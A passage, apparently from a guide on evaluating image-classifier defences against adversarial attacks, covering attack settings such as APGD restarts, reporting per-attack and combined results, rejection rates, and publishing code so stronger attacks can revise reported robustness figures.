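| Combined result, image by image | The attacks may break different images |

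ART's version of APGD scored low because of its default number of restarts. A report that said only "APGD with 2,000 queries" would not have explained the low score. Cinà and colleagues advise testers to check an implementation before relying on it.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a few varied, carefully tuned attacks rather than many similar ones with default settings. Running both PGD and the basic iterative method, for example, adds little. Reporting each attack's result alongside the combined figure is still useful, because readers can then see whether a gradient-free attack did suspiciously well.

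If a defence can refuse to classify an image, the report should also state how often it refuses ordinary ones. Otherwise, a model could appear robust by rejecting most of its inputs. A chart of robustness against the rejection rate for ordinary images, at different thresholds, lets readers compare defences that reject different shares of images.

Publishing the code and the exact model lets others try stronger attacks. If a defence's developers report 99% accuracy under attack and a stronger attack later lowers it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want future papers to cite 80%, because the original figure was wrong.
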